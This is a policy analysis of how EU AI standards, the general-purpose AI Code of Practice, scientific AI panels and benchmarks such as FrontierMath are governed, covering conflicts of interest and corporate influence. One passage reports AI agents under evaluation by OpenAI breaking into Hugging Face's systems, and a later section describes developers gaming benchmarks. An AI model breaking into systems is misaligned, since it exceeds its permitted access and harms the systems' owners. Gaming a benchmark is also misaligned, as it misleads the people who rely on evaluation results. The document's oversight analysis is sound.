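Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions and can make recommendations but not binding orders. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside her remit, so the complaint was about the Commission. It alleged that the Commission had failed to make them publish who belongs to JTC 21, whose interests the members represent, and what happens at the committee's meetings. It also alleged that the Commission had failed to secure a balance of interests. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, which require members to declare conflicts of interest.

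The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she singled out the Commission's statement to the campaigners that it was not responsible for the content that CEN and CENELEC produce "or the way in which they produce it". She found this hard to reconcile with two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated a harmonised standard for building materials as part of EU law, partly because the Commission closely supervises how such standards are developed. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), which concerned toy safety, it held for the same reason that the public interest required harmonised standards to be disclosed.

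In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted a duty of "detailed monitoring" and described the observers and the review of drafts. It conceded little on openness. The Commission argued that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, so the 2024 judgment does not extend to drafts, minutes or lists of members. It also argued that disclosing preparatory work would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which make money by selling standards. Finally, it said it did not hold the information, because the platform its officials could access recorded which national body had appointed each expert but not the expert's employer.

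That last point weakens the Commission's other assurances. Its officials can watch a meeting and judge whether a clause fits the law, but they could not have established from those records whether six supporters of the clause worked for one company. Declaring affiliations would also be useful during drafting, because knowing who wrote a standard can no longer affect its text once the Official Journal cites it.

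The Commission also rejected conflict-of-interest rules modelled on those for expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying that rule to JTC 21 would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge. This is a good argument against requiring members to be free of conflicts. It doesn't rule out requiring them to disclose conflicts, since an engineer could state publicly that she works for Microsoft and stay on the committee.

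The committee's confidentiality rule is somewhat narrower than critics have suggested. *Bias baked in* quotes the code of conduct as committing participants not to reveal the identity or affiliation of others. The full sentence applies this restriction to people who use information from a meeting when that information is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent. Members can therefore say they belong to JTC 21, as many do on LinkedIn. But the minutes are not public, and one participant believed the rules prevented any discussion of who was on the committee.

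In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho wrote that the reply had clarified the Commission's monitoring but that transparency remained unresolved. The Court had not decided whether the public interest also requires the disclosure of agendas, minutes and participant lists. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission could use to demand more openness.

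The European Ombudsman issued her decision on 25 November 2026, sixteen months after the complaint. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards organisations accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society participation. She still encouraged it to use the means it had to make the organisations more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. The Ombudsman's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), opened with that request rather than the finding of no maladministration.

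The finding clears the Commission's supervision. It does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced, which was never within the Ombudsman's power to certify.

### Faster drafting and the Commission's fallback

JTC 21 missed the April 2025 deadline set in the original request. In *Shaping the Future* (2025), a July statement, CEN and CENELEC promised to work faster while keeping to openness, transparency, consensus and inclusiveness, and said the Commission would also have to cite finished standards faster. In October 2025 their technical boards adopted exceptional measures for AI. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that won the vote at the enquiry stage could be published without a separate formal vote.

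Critics objected that this sacrificed consensus and inclusiveness for speed. A small drafting group gives more influence to whoever chooses its members, and to large companies that can spare staff at short notice. Without the formal vote, national bodies cannot reject a text after seeing how the drafters dealt with their comments. Organisations without a vote also lose influence, because they depend on long working-group discussions to persuade others. But if only about five people in a national committee really write standards, as the official quoted earlier said, a small drafting group may mostly have made an existing habit official.

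The draft on quality management was the first to reach public enquiry, at the end of October 2025. By 12 February 2026, almost 33 months after the first request, the Commission had not cited any harmonised standard for the AI Act in the Official Journal. It told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay and might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

Lawmakers moved the deadline instead. In November 2025 the Commission proposed, in a package called the digital omnibus, that the start of the duties for high-risk systems should depend partly on whether standards and other support were ready. In its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), ETUC expected the package to have little effect on JTC 21's work. Even so, the proposed link would have given any company that wanted to delay its legal duties a reason to slow the committee down. The Council gave its final approval in June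 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law as adopted postpones the duties to fixed dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Further delay in JTC 21 will therefore not by itself postpone the duties, but it will leave companies with less guidance when they begin.

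Article 41 of the Act also lets the Commission bypass the committee by adopting *common specifications*, technical requirements that give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. It may do so if no suitable standard is expected within a reasonable time and the standards organisations have refused a request, missed the deadline, ignored the terms of the request or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. Representatives of the member states vote on the text. A provider that does not follow the specifications must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

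Yeung and Shaw argue that the Commission should use this power to write the specifications itself. The strongest reason for this is that engineering cannot settle how much bias a hiring system may show, or how much risk to a person's rights is acceptable. In *Inclusive AI governance*, Galvagna (2023) found that standards bodies appeared to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. Responsibility would also be clearer, because EU rules on access to documents cover the Commission, and people can read its acts for free and challenge them in court.

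The Commission is reluctant to adopt common specifications. It told the Ombudsman that it had no current plan for them and valued the consensus of industry and society that standards reflect, but that it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The National Board of Trade Sweden's *Common Specifications* recommends reserving them for well-defined exceptional cases and asks for clearer safeguards on transparency, inclusiveness and legitimacy in how they are drafted. These safeguards matter because a dominant developer that loses its place on the committee can still lobby the officials, and unless the Commission publishes drafts and the comments on them, outsiders may learn less than they did before.

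There is also some doubt about what the Commission would use the power for. KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, notes in *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* that the Commission now links common specifications to competitiveness. A specification written mainly to spare companies a long wait could be weaker on fundamental rights than the standard it replaces.

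*For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes keeping the committees but narrowing their discretion. The Commission's internal scrutiny board would check that a proposed law did not delegate lawmaking to the committees. When requesting a standard, the Commission could also specify whether the drafters should work only within the European system or with ISO and the IEC. A clear instruction in 2023 might have saved JTC 21 much of the year it spent arguing about ISO/IEC 42001.

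On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed to replace Regulation 1025/2012. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), it wants to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four by setting clearer deadlines and clarifying when it may fall back on common specifications. The proposal would also let other standards organisations contribute. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open source, and expects open source communities to benefit considerably. Admitting more organisations could also help a consortium of leading developers, depending on the conditions that lawmakers attach. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) supports the proposal's aims but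 calls for stronger representation for small firms.

### The Code of Practice and its chairs

The AI Act required the AI Office to organise a code of practice for general-purpose models by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties for these models began to apply. Providers may rely on the code to show that they comply until a harmonised standard exists, but following it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

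In July 2024 the AI Office invited applications from people who wanted to take part or to lead the drafting. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest. On 30 September the AI Office announced 13 chairs and vice-chairs for four working groups, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and several academics in law and computing. It had selected them for their expertise, their ability to do the work, and their independence, and had also considered geography and gender. The independence criterion ruled out anyone with a financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality. The Commission considers a very similar rule unworkable for JTC 21, but it was workable here because developers could contribute their knowledge without being chairs or vice-chairs.

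The terms protected the chairs from developers better than from the Commission, which appointed them, set their timetable and would judge the result. A declaration of interests also cannot settle every case. A professor may have no contract with a developer but hope for one, or may depend on a developer for access to models. The AI Office did publish the 13 names, so anyone could look into their backgrounds, whereas people outside JTC 21 cannot do this for all of its experts.

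The chairs collected written comments, held working group meetings and revised the text after each round. Providers of general-purpose models also attended dedicated workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, without other interested parties present. Corporate Europe Observatory complained of privileged access and predicted that providers would do "the bulk of the work". The prediction was wrong, or at least premature, since the chairs kept control of the drafting. The complaint about access is harder to dismiss, because a company that can explain to a chair why a measure is impractical, and answer follow-up questions, has a better chance of changing it than a charity that submits one written comment among hundreds.

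There were reasons for separate meetings, since the duties fall on the providers and some details of how they secure or test their models are unsuitable for a call with hundreds of participants. But the chairs could have invited a few independent evaluators and security researchers, under the same confidentiality terms, to check what the providers told them. Without these experts, the chairs had to judge claims about cost and feasibility mainly from their own knowledge.

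The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late. The drafts are public, so anyone can see what changed. The most disputed change concerned *systemic risks*, the large-scale dangers that providers of the most advanced models must assess. The first draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination alongside cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over a model. The third draft moved discrimination to a list of additional risks that providers might consider, and civil-society groups objected. The final code requires providers to assess four risks in every case: those weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over which to pursue.

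This change suited the developers, who had less to assess, but that does not prove they caused it. Several of the chairs specialise in catastrophic risks, and one could reasonably argue that discrimination comes from the way a hiring or lending system uses a model, which other parts of the Act cover. Records of the provider workshops would help decide between these explanations by showing who asked for the change and what reasons the chairs accepted.

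By August 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Its refusal is some evidence that the chairs did not simply write down what every large developer wanted. It also exposed a weakness in the method, because a company that dislikes the code can stay out and show compliance with the Act by other means. The chairs knew this as they wrote. If most of the leading developers had threatened to stay out, the chairs would have had to choose between making the code stricter and getting companies to use it.

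The Commission could reduce the value of staying out by adopting the code through an implementing act, which would give the code "general validity" across the EU. In February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into how the Commission decides whether to do so, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026). The inquiry also covered possible discrepancies between the code and the Commission's guidelines, and the reporting of energy consumption.

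### The two methods compared

| | Harmonised standards (JTC 21) | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the pen | Experts appointed by national bodies, including developers' employees | 13 chairs and vice-chairs appointed by the AI Office, without disqualifying interests |
| Who can block the text | National bodies by voting, the Commission by refusing to cite it | The Commission and member states by finding it inadequate; each developer can decline to sign |
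| What outsiders can see | Drafts at public enquiry, a newsletter and a progress overview, but no minutes or list of members | Every main draft and the names of the chairs, but not the full discussions with providers |
| Time taken | Almost 33 months from the first request to February 2026, with no standard cited | Just over nine months from the appointment of the chairs to the final text |
| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity once cited | A recognised way to show compliance, without that presumption |

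The difference in speed is large, but the two texts serve different purposes. JTC 21 has to write requirements that a company or an assessor can check in products as different as exam software and medical devices, and it has to get them through votes by national bodies. The code addresses a small number of companies that build similar models, and it leaves some of the hardest decisions to them. Providers must define in advance the level of systemic risk they will accept and explain how they will measure it, but the code does not set that level. In the invented case of the network attacks, a code like this would require the leading developer to publish or report a limit and justify it, but the developer could still choose 20 per cent.

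Independent drafting would therefore not have been enough to protect that threshold. It would have prevented the developer's two engineers from writing the two-hour limit into the text, and their colleagues would have had to persuade a chair with no stake in the outcome. JTC 21 could have the same protection if CEN and CENELEC applied the chairs' independence rule to its convenors and editors, a few dozen people at most, and let the companies' other experts stay. That would answer the Commission's objection that conflict-of-interest rules would drive industry out. The difficulty would be finding qualified people with no ties to a developer for work that can last three years or more, compared with less than a year for the 13 people the AI Office needed.

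## Separating the review of evidence from the writing of rules

The chairs of the Code of Practice had no stake in any developer, but they still relied on others for facts about AI models. Whoever selects and summarises those facts can narrow a rule-setter's choices before anyone writes a draft. In medicine, air-pollution research and climate science, the review of evidence therefore has its own people and procedures, and three international panels now do similar work for AI.

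### How a summary can narrow a decision

In the invented test of network attacks, the model took over the network in 3 of 25 attempts. Suppose the committee asks a scientific panel how this result bears on the two limits it debated, 5 and 20 per cent. If the panel looks for proof of danger, it will report no proof that the model exceeds either limit. Even a model with a true success rate of 5 per cent would succeed three or more times in 25 attempts about 13 per cent of the time, so by the usual scientific convention the result could be chance. If the panel looks for proof of safety, it will report no proof that the model stays below either limit, because a model with a true rate of 20 per cent would succeed three times or fewer about 23 per cent of the time. Both reports would be accurate, but the committee would probably allow the release after reading the first and forbid it after reading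 the second.

The choice of studies can matter as much as the burden of proof. In 2009 the European Society of Cardiology recommended beta-blockers, which slow the heart, for many patients about to have surgery. Don Poldermans, who chaired its guideline committee, had led the DECREASE trials, an important part of the evidence for the recommendation. His university dismissed him in 2011 for breaches of research integrity, which he said were not deliberate. A later meta-analysis by Bouri and colleagues in *Heart* pooled nine other trials and found that starting the drugs before surgery raised deaths within 30 days by 27 per cent.

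Even when everyone accepts the same facts, how those facts are described can favour one kind of rule. In September 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief about AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating when they broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. The panel treated the incident largely as a problem of how developers train agents. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) calls it a failure of corporate oversight. A legislature will probably ask for better training methods if it accepts the panel's description, and consider who should pay damages if it accepts the paper's.

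The critics also object to the brief's statement that there is no reliable estimate of how likely AI is to marginalise humanity or drive it extinct. They think this makes a contested scenario look like a neutral reason for concern, when corporate liability would be reason enough to act. They overstate the contrast somewhat, since the UN's press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson.

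### Separate teams for medical guidelines

The World Health Organization (WHO) tightened its procedure for clinical guidelines after a 2007 study in *The Lancet* found that its departments leaned on expert opinion and rarely used systematic reviews. It now divides the work:

1. WHO staff and a guideline development group of outside experts agree on the questions. Each question names the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes that matter.
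2. A review team searches for all relevant studies under a written protocol and rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low.
3. The guideline development group weighs benefits, harms, costs and patients' preferences, then agrees or votes on recommendations, which may be strong or conditional.
4. Outside reviewers check the draft for errors, and a standing WHO committee checks that the group followed the procedure.

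The review team rates the certainty of the evidence before the guideline group decides how strong a recommendation should be, so nobody has to exaggerate the evidence to act. WHO can strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence, for example when patients would otherwise probably die, but it has to state that the evidence is weak.

The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology (AHA/ACC) also require that the chair and more than half of a guideline's writing committee have no relevant ties to industry. Members with relevant ties may join the discussion but may not draft or vote on the recommendations those ties affect. The published guideline lists the members' ties and recusals.

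For their 2014 guideline on heart risks in surgery, the two associations also appointed a separate evidence review committee. It analysed the beta-blocker trials with and without the DECREASE data. In the DECREASE trials, patients on beta-blockers died at 0.42 times the rate of the others, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. In the remaining trials, they died at 1.30 times the rate of the others. The recommendation writers could see how much the evidence depended on one researcher's work.

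A recused expert can still persuade colleagues during the discussion, and the rule depends on members declaring their ties. But the rule does suit AI standards, because it lets a developer's engineer share what they know in the discussion.

### An institute that both sides fund

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston is a closer precedent for AI, because it takes money from the industry whose products it studies. Since 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the makers of vehicles and engines have each supplied about half of its core budget. An independent board oversees two committees with separate members. The Research Committee chooses and supervises projects. The Review Committee, which has no part in that work, assesses the finished studies, and HEI publishes the committee's commentary alongside each study whatever the result. HEI takes no position on what the regulations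 should be.

Its best-known case began with the Harvard Six Cities study, published in 1993, which followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. It found that, after adjustment for smoking and other factors, the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. The EPA relied on this study, and on a larger one using data from the American Cancer Society, when it proposed limits on fine particles. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality and refused to publish their records, but in 1997 it asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis.

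HEI selected a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa and appointed an expert panel to oversee the work. The team first checked the data against original records and repeated the calculations. It found minor errors and calculated an excess death rate of 28 per cent, almost the same as the original result. It then tried other statistical models and added variables the Harvard researchers had not used. The link between pollution and mortality remained, but it was stronger among people with less education, and in the Cancer Society data sulphur dioxide was also associated with mortality. A group from HEI's Review Committee assessed the work separately before HEI published it in 2000.

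The reanalysis convinced many critics that Harvard had not hidden a mistake, without exposing anyone's medical history. But it took three years, and the EPA had already adopted its limits in 1997. It also did not settle the argument about confidential data. In January 2021 the EPA adopted a rule that gave greater weight to studies whose data others could examine. The rule would have counted against much research on human health, but a federal court struck it down within a month.

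An AI version of HEI would need the raw records of a developer's tests and access to the same model, since its reanalysts would not uncover an error in the data by rereading the developer's report. It would also need a funder whose interests differ from the industry's. The EPA and the carmakers could each expect the other to object to a biased study, but an institute funded only by AI developers would not have that check.

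### The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy

The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of conflict can undermine a report from even a fully competent panel. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) adopted its first conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after an error about Himalayan glaciers and questions about its leaders' outside interests prompted a review by the world's science academies.

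The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy covers its leaders, authors, review editors and technical staff. It defines a conflict as a current interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. Strong opinions about climate change do not count, and the IPCC tries to balance them by choosing authors with different views. People declare their interests on a confidential form and update it when something changes. The IPCC normally excludes anyone who cannot resolve a conflict. In exceptional cases it may keep an expert whose contribution is unique, provided it can manage the conflict and discloses it publicly.

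In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) contrast the IPCC's confidential disclosure forms with the European Medicines Agency's searchable database of individual declarations of interests. They consider governments a greater threat to the IPCC's independence than funders, because governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line. However, the IPCC's authors can reject wording that contradicts the underlying report, and the IPCC publishes the comments on its drafts with the authors' replies. Readers can therefore see what changes an oil company or a ministry requested and whether they were made.

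### Three panels for AI

The International AI Safety Report, the oldest of the three AI projects, is a periodic assessment that governments commissioned at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Britain chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to its advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed and together had full discretion over the content. The chair has ultimate responsibility for the text.

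Companies comment on drafts as outside reviewers, alongside civil-society groups. Reviewers of the January 2025 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The writers do not have to accept any comment, which is a stronger protection than JTC 21 offers. But the report lists the reviewers without publishing their comments or the writers' replies. If a passage about cyberattacks became milder between drafts, readers could not tell whether a company had corrected a mistake or pushed for gentler wording.

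The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has more formal rules. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up a panel of 40 people who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. Candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must continue to do so. An early UN draft (2025) only encouraged disclosure, but the draft of 24 June required it.

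No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. That prevents one company from packing the panel, but it would not stop 20 companies from filling all 40 seats. Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that four members hold their main jobs at large US technology companies. Those four cannot outvote the other 36, but the resolution has no recusal rule, so it leaves open whether they may help draft a passage about their employers.

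Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains that governments could not agree on detailed procedures and left the panel's elected leaders to write them. He also recalls that governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, because UN agencies compete for influence over AI. The office coordinates the secretariat despite that objection. The UN's *FAQ* says that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve its findings. Three staff members help with drafting. They answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University on administration.

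The panel is funded by voluntary contributions, which the resolution says must be public. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors. Tucker and colleagues noted in July 2026 that the report omitted the amounts, any conditions and individual members' declarations of interest, but stressed that this was not evidence of capture. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed AI companies the panel assessed. Published declarations would have let readers judge these ties from the start, though the ties do not establish that a donor changed a finding.

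States can also have a stake in who sits on the panel. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

The EU's scientific panel has the strictest rules. It advises the AI Office on general-purpose models, and the European Commission's (2025) call for members lists tasks such as helping to assess capabilities and advising on which models pose systemic risk. In its implementing regulation, the EU (2025) limits the panel to 60 experts and expects all of them to be independent of any provider of AI systems or models. The AI Act also requires each expert to publish a declaration of interests and the AI Office to manage conflicts.

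| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Governments and international bodies nominate advisers; the chair leads the writing | General Assembly appoints 40 people from the Secretary-General's list | Commission selects up to 60 experts after an open call |
| Disclosure | Contributors' names and affiliations | Compulsory, but no individual declarations published by July 2026 | Public declaration from every expert |
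| Recusal | No rule in the report itself | No rule in the founding resolution | AI Office manages conflicts; rules of procedure add detail |
| Funding | UK government supports the secretariat | Voluntary contributions from named donors | EU budget |
| Company data | No power to demand it | No power to demand it | Commission may demand it if the panel gives good reasons |
| Last word on the text | Chair and experts | Panel members | Panel members |

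The EU panel depends more on the Commission than the other two depend on their hosts. It adopts its rules of procedure by simple majority, but only on a proposal from its secretariat, which the Commission provides, and with the secretariat's agreement. The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and the Commission then decides whether to act. This keeps the experts out of enforcement, but it also means the Commission could leave an alert unanswered to avoid a dispute with a large developer.

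### Evidence from the companies under assessment

Even if a panel's members are independent, the evidence they review may not be. The UN panel may only synthesise and analyse existing research. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) had asked for a clear statement that the panel would not conduct new research. The final wording is close to that request, but this doesn't show that business lobbying produced it, since the IPCC has a similar limit. However, climate scientists can use temperature records from public agencies, whereas a few companies hold most of the corresponding records for the newest AI models.

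The UN panel acknowledges in its preliminary report that the companies being evaluated largely design the safety evaluation methods themselves, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. According to Kalkar and colleagues, developers also largely control who conducts the tests and how others interpret the results. A panel that collects every published study could still miss a test that a company abandoned after a bad result.

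Tucker and colleagues complain that the UN panel gives this warning and then relies heavily on evidence from developers or organisations close to them, without explaining how it corrects for the dependence. The reference list partly supports them. When the panel reports that leading developers restrict models above certain risk thresholds, and that nobody outside the companies verifies those thresholds, all six sources it cites are publications by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Company documents are a good source for what a policy says, but a poor one for whether the company follows it.

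The panels also draw on one another. When the UN panel states that safety assurance largely depends on developers' goodwill, it cites the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the UN panel. The citation is proper, because the report brought together more than 100 experts, but a legislator who finds the same conclusion in both sources should not count it as two separate confirmations.

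The Hugging Face incident is a harder case because the evidence made its source look bad. A company has little obvious reason to invent a security failure, so its admission may deserve more trust than a favourable test result. Tucker and colleagues, however, argue that startling accounts of AI behaviour advertise how powerful the models are. The UN panel could not demand OpenAI's internal logs to check, so it had to rely on what the companies, and the evaluators they gave access to, had released.

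Only the EU panel has a way around this. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can ask the Commission to request information it needs for its work from a provider, and a provider that supplies false information risks a fine. The Commission may decline, and even if it agrees, the panel would be reading the provider's records rather than running its own tests. The Act also allows the Commission to evaluate a model and to appoint independent experts, including panel members, to do so. A reanalysis like HEI's is therefore legally possible in the EU, at least for models on the European market.

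All three panels could adopt an easier measure immediately. WHO's reviewers rate how certain each finding is. An AI panel could do the same and also record who produced the finding, who paid for it, and whether anyone outside the company had repeated it. Readers would then know when a claim about a model's safety rested on a single company test that no one had repeated. These labels would not reveal results that a company had withheld.

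### How much evidence a rule needs

If the companies hold most of the evidence, a government that waits for strong proof of harm is in effect waiting for the companies to supply it. Researchers and politicians disagree about how long a government should wait.

People who want strong evidence before rules are written argue that mistaken rules are costly and hard to repeal. In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, partly because it was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and other researchers, asked policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of existing tools. A chatbot that repeats a textbook may add little risk, in which case a rule against it would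 burden developers without making people much safer.

Demanding evidence can also protect against capture. When the evidence is thin, officials may follow whichever expert or company is most persuasive, and a dominant developer could promote a speculative danger to get rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Tucker and colleagues warn that describing existing laws as inadequate may encourage arbitrary intervention. They cite a June 2026 US export-control order that forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide. The government reversed it after 18 days, without any process set out in statute.

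*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that a high standard of proof favours the companies that control the research. For decades, tobacco companies paid for studies that raised doubts, then cited those doubts as a reason to delay regulation. The paper calls for early regulation that would produce more evidence, and lists 15 goals for governments, such as requiring developers to document risks and give researchers access.

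The speed of AI development strengthens the case against waiting. The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which proof may arrive too late to be useful. It cites one study that found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become about 35 to 512 times as long in three years, the time HEI needed for its reanalysis. The panel's first comprehensive report is not due until 2027 (UN, 2026). Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" when he launched the preliminary version (UN News, 2026).

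Much of the disagreement disappears if the strength of evidence required for a rule depends on what the rule does. A permanent ban on a type of model should require strong evidence because it could destroy a business. A duty to report serious incidents should require less, because it imposes little burden, is easy to repeal, and provides the facts needed to decide whether a stricter rule is necessary. Bommasani and colleagues also supported greater transparency and early detection of risks, so the two sides are closer on reporting duties than on bans. They still disagree strongly about dangers that might be irreversible the first time they occur, because incident reports would come too late.

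California took roughly this course a year after the veto. Its 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. The state defines what counts as an incident, but the developer, which has the logs, usually decides whether an event meets that definition.

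## Who owns, funds and sees the test questions

California's incident reports come from the developers' own logs. Developers can also influence benchmark scores, even though somebody else usually writes the questions and marks the answers. A developer that pays for a benchmark may have a say in which tasks go in. If it sees the questions beforehand, it can train a model on them or on close imitations. If the benchmark allows private testing, it can try many versions of a model and publish only the best result. It may also receive more data than its rivals about what users ask, which helps it prepare for later rounds. If it has a right to withdraw scores, it can keep failures out of the public record.

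Most of these problems arose in two disputes, one over a mathematics benchmark and the other over a chatbot ranking. The owners of both have since changed some of their rules.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. Its problems are original and mostly secret, and a specialist would typically need several hours to solve one. A program checks the final answer.

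OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems that form the core of the FrontierMath benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The company received the problems and the solutions. Epoch AI may test any developer's model and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore study the problems, while rivals tested on the same benchmark could not.

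The public learned this in stages. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor. It asked before the November launch but did not get permission until shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December. *bruce's shortform*, a forum post, traced the acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to the 20 December version of the FrontierMath paper. Epoch AI did not disclose who owned the problems and who could see them until January 2025, after complaints. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about the arrangement. The contract would have let Epoch AI tell them that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open with them.

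OpenAI also promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally, as Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu wrote in the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. A verbal promise is hard to enforce, and a promise not to train still allows milder uses, such as testing several versions of a model on the problems and keeping the best one. An OpenAI employee denied that the company had used FrontierMath in any way to guide the development of o3. Nobody has produced evidence to the contrary, but Epoch AI had not yet finished the held-out problems that would have let it check.

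When OpenAI announced o3, it reported a score of more than 25 per cent. Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10 per cent. The gap is poor evidence of cheating, because the two tests differed in other ways. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch AI's explanation that one test may have used 180 problems and the other 290. It also quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested an early o3 on its own benchmark and said that the released version was a different model that used less computing power. People who read the announcement in December could not have known that the score would not apply to the released model.

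Epoch AI's remedy was a *held-out test set* of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. This is only partial protection, since a company with the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them. The set is also so small that a leak adding 10 percentage points to a model's score on the other 250 problems could easily go unnoticed. If a model's true success rate were 25 per cent on both sets, its two measured scores would still differ by chance, by up to about 13 points in 95 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI later commissioned 50 harder problems, called Tier 4, and Epoch AI (2026) reports that 20 of them form a private held-out set.

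Secrecy also made mistakes harder to find, because outside mathematicians had no access to most of the answers. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in only 2 per cent of the problems, but allowed for a true rate of 10 per cent. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The corrected version came out in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the final figure at 42 per cent, with 135 of the 350 problems corrected and another 12 removed. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists OpenAI as the client for a FrontierMath data audit in 2026, so the sponsor was involved in checking the benchmark as well as creating it.

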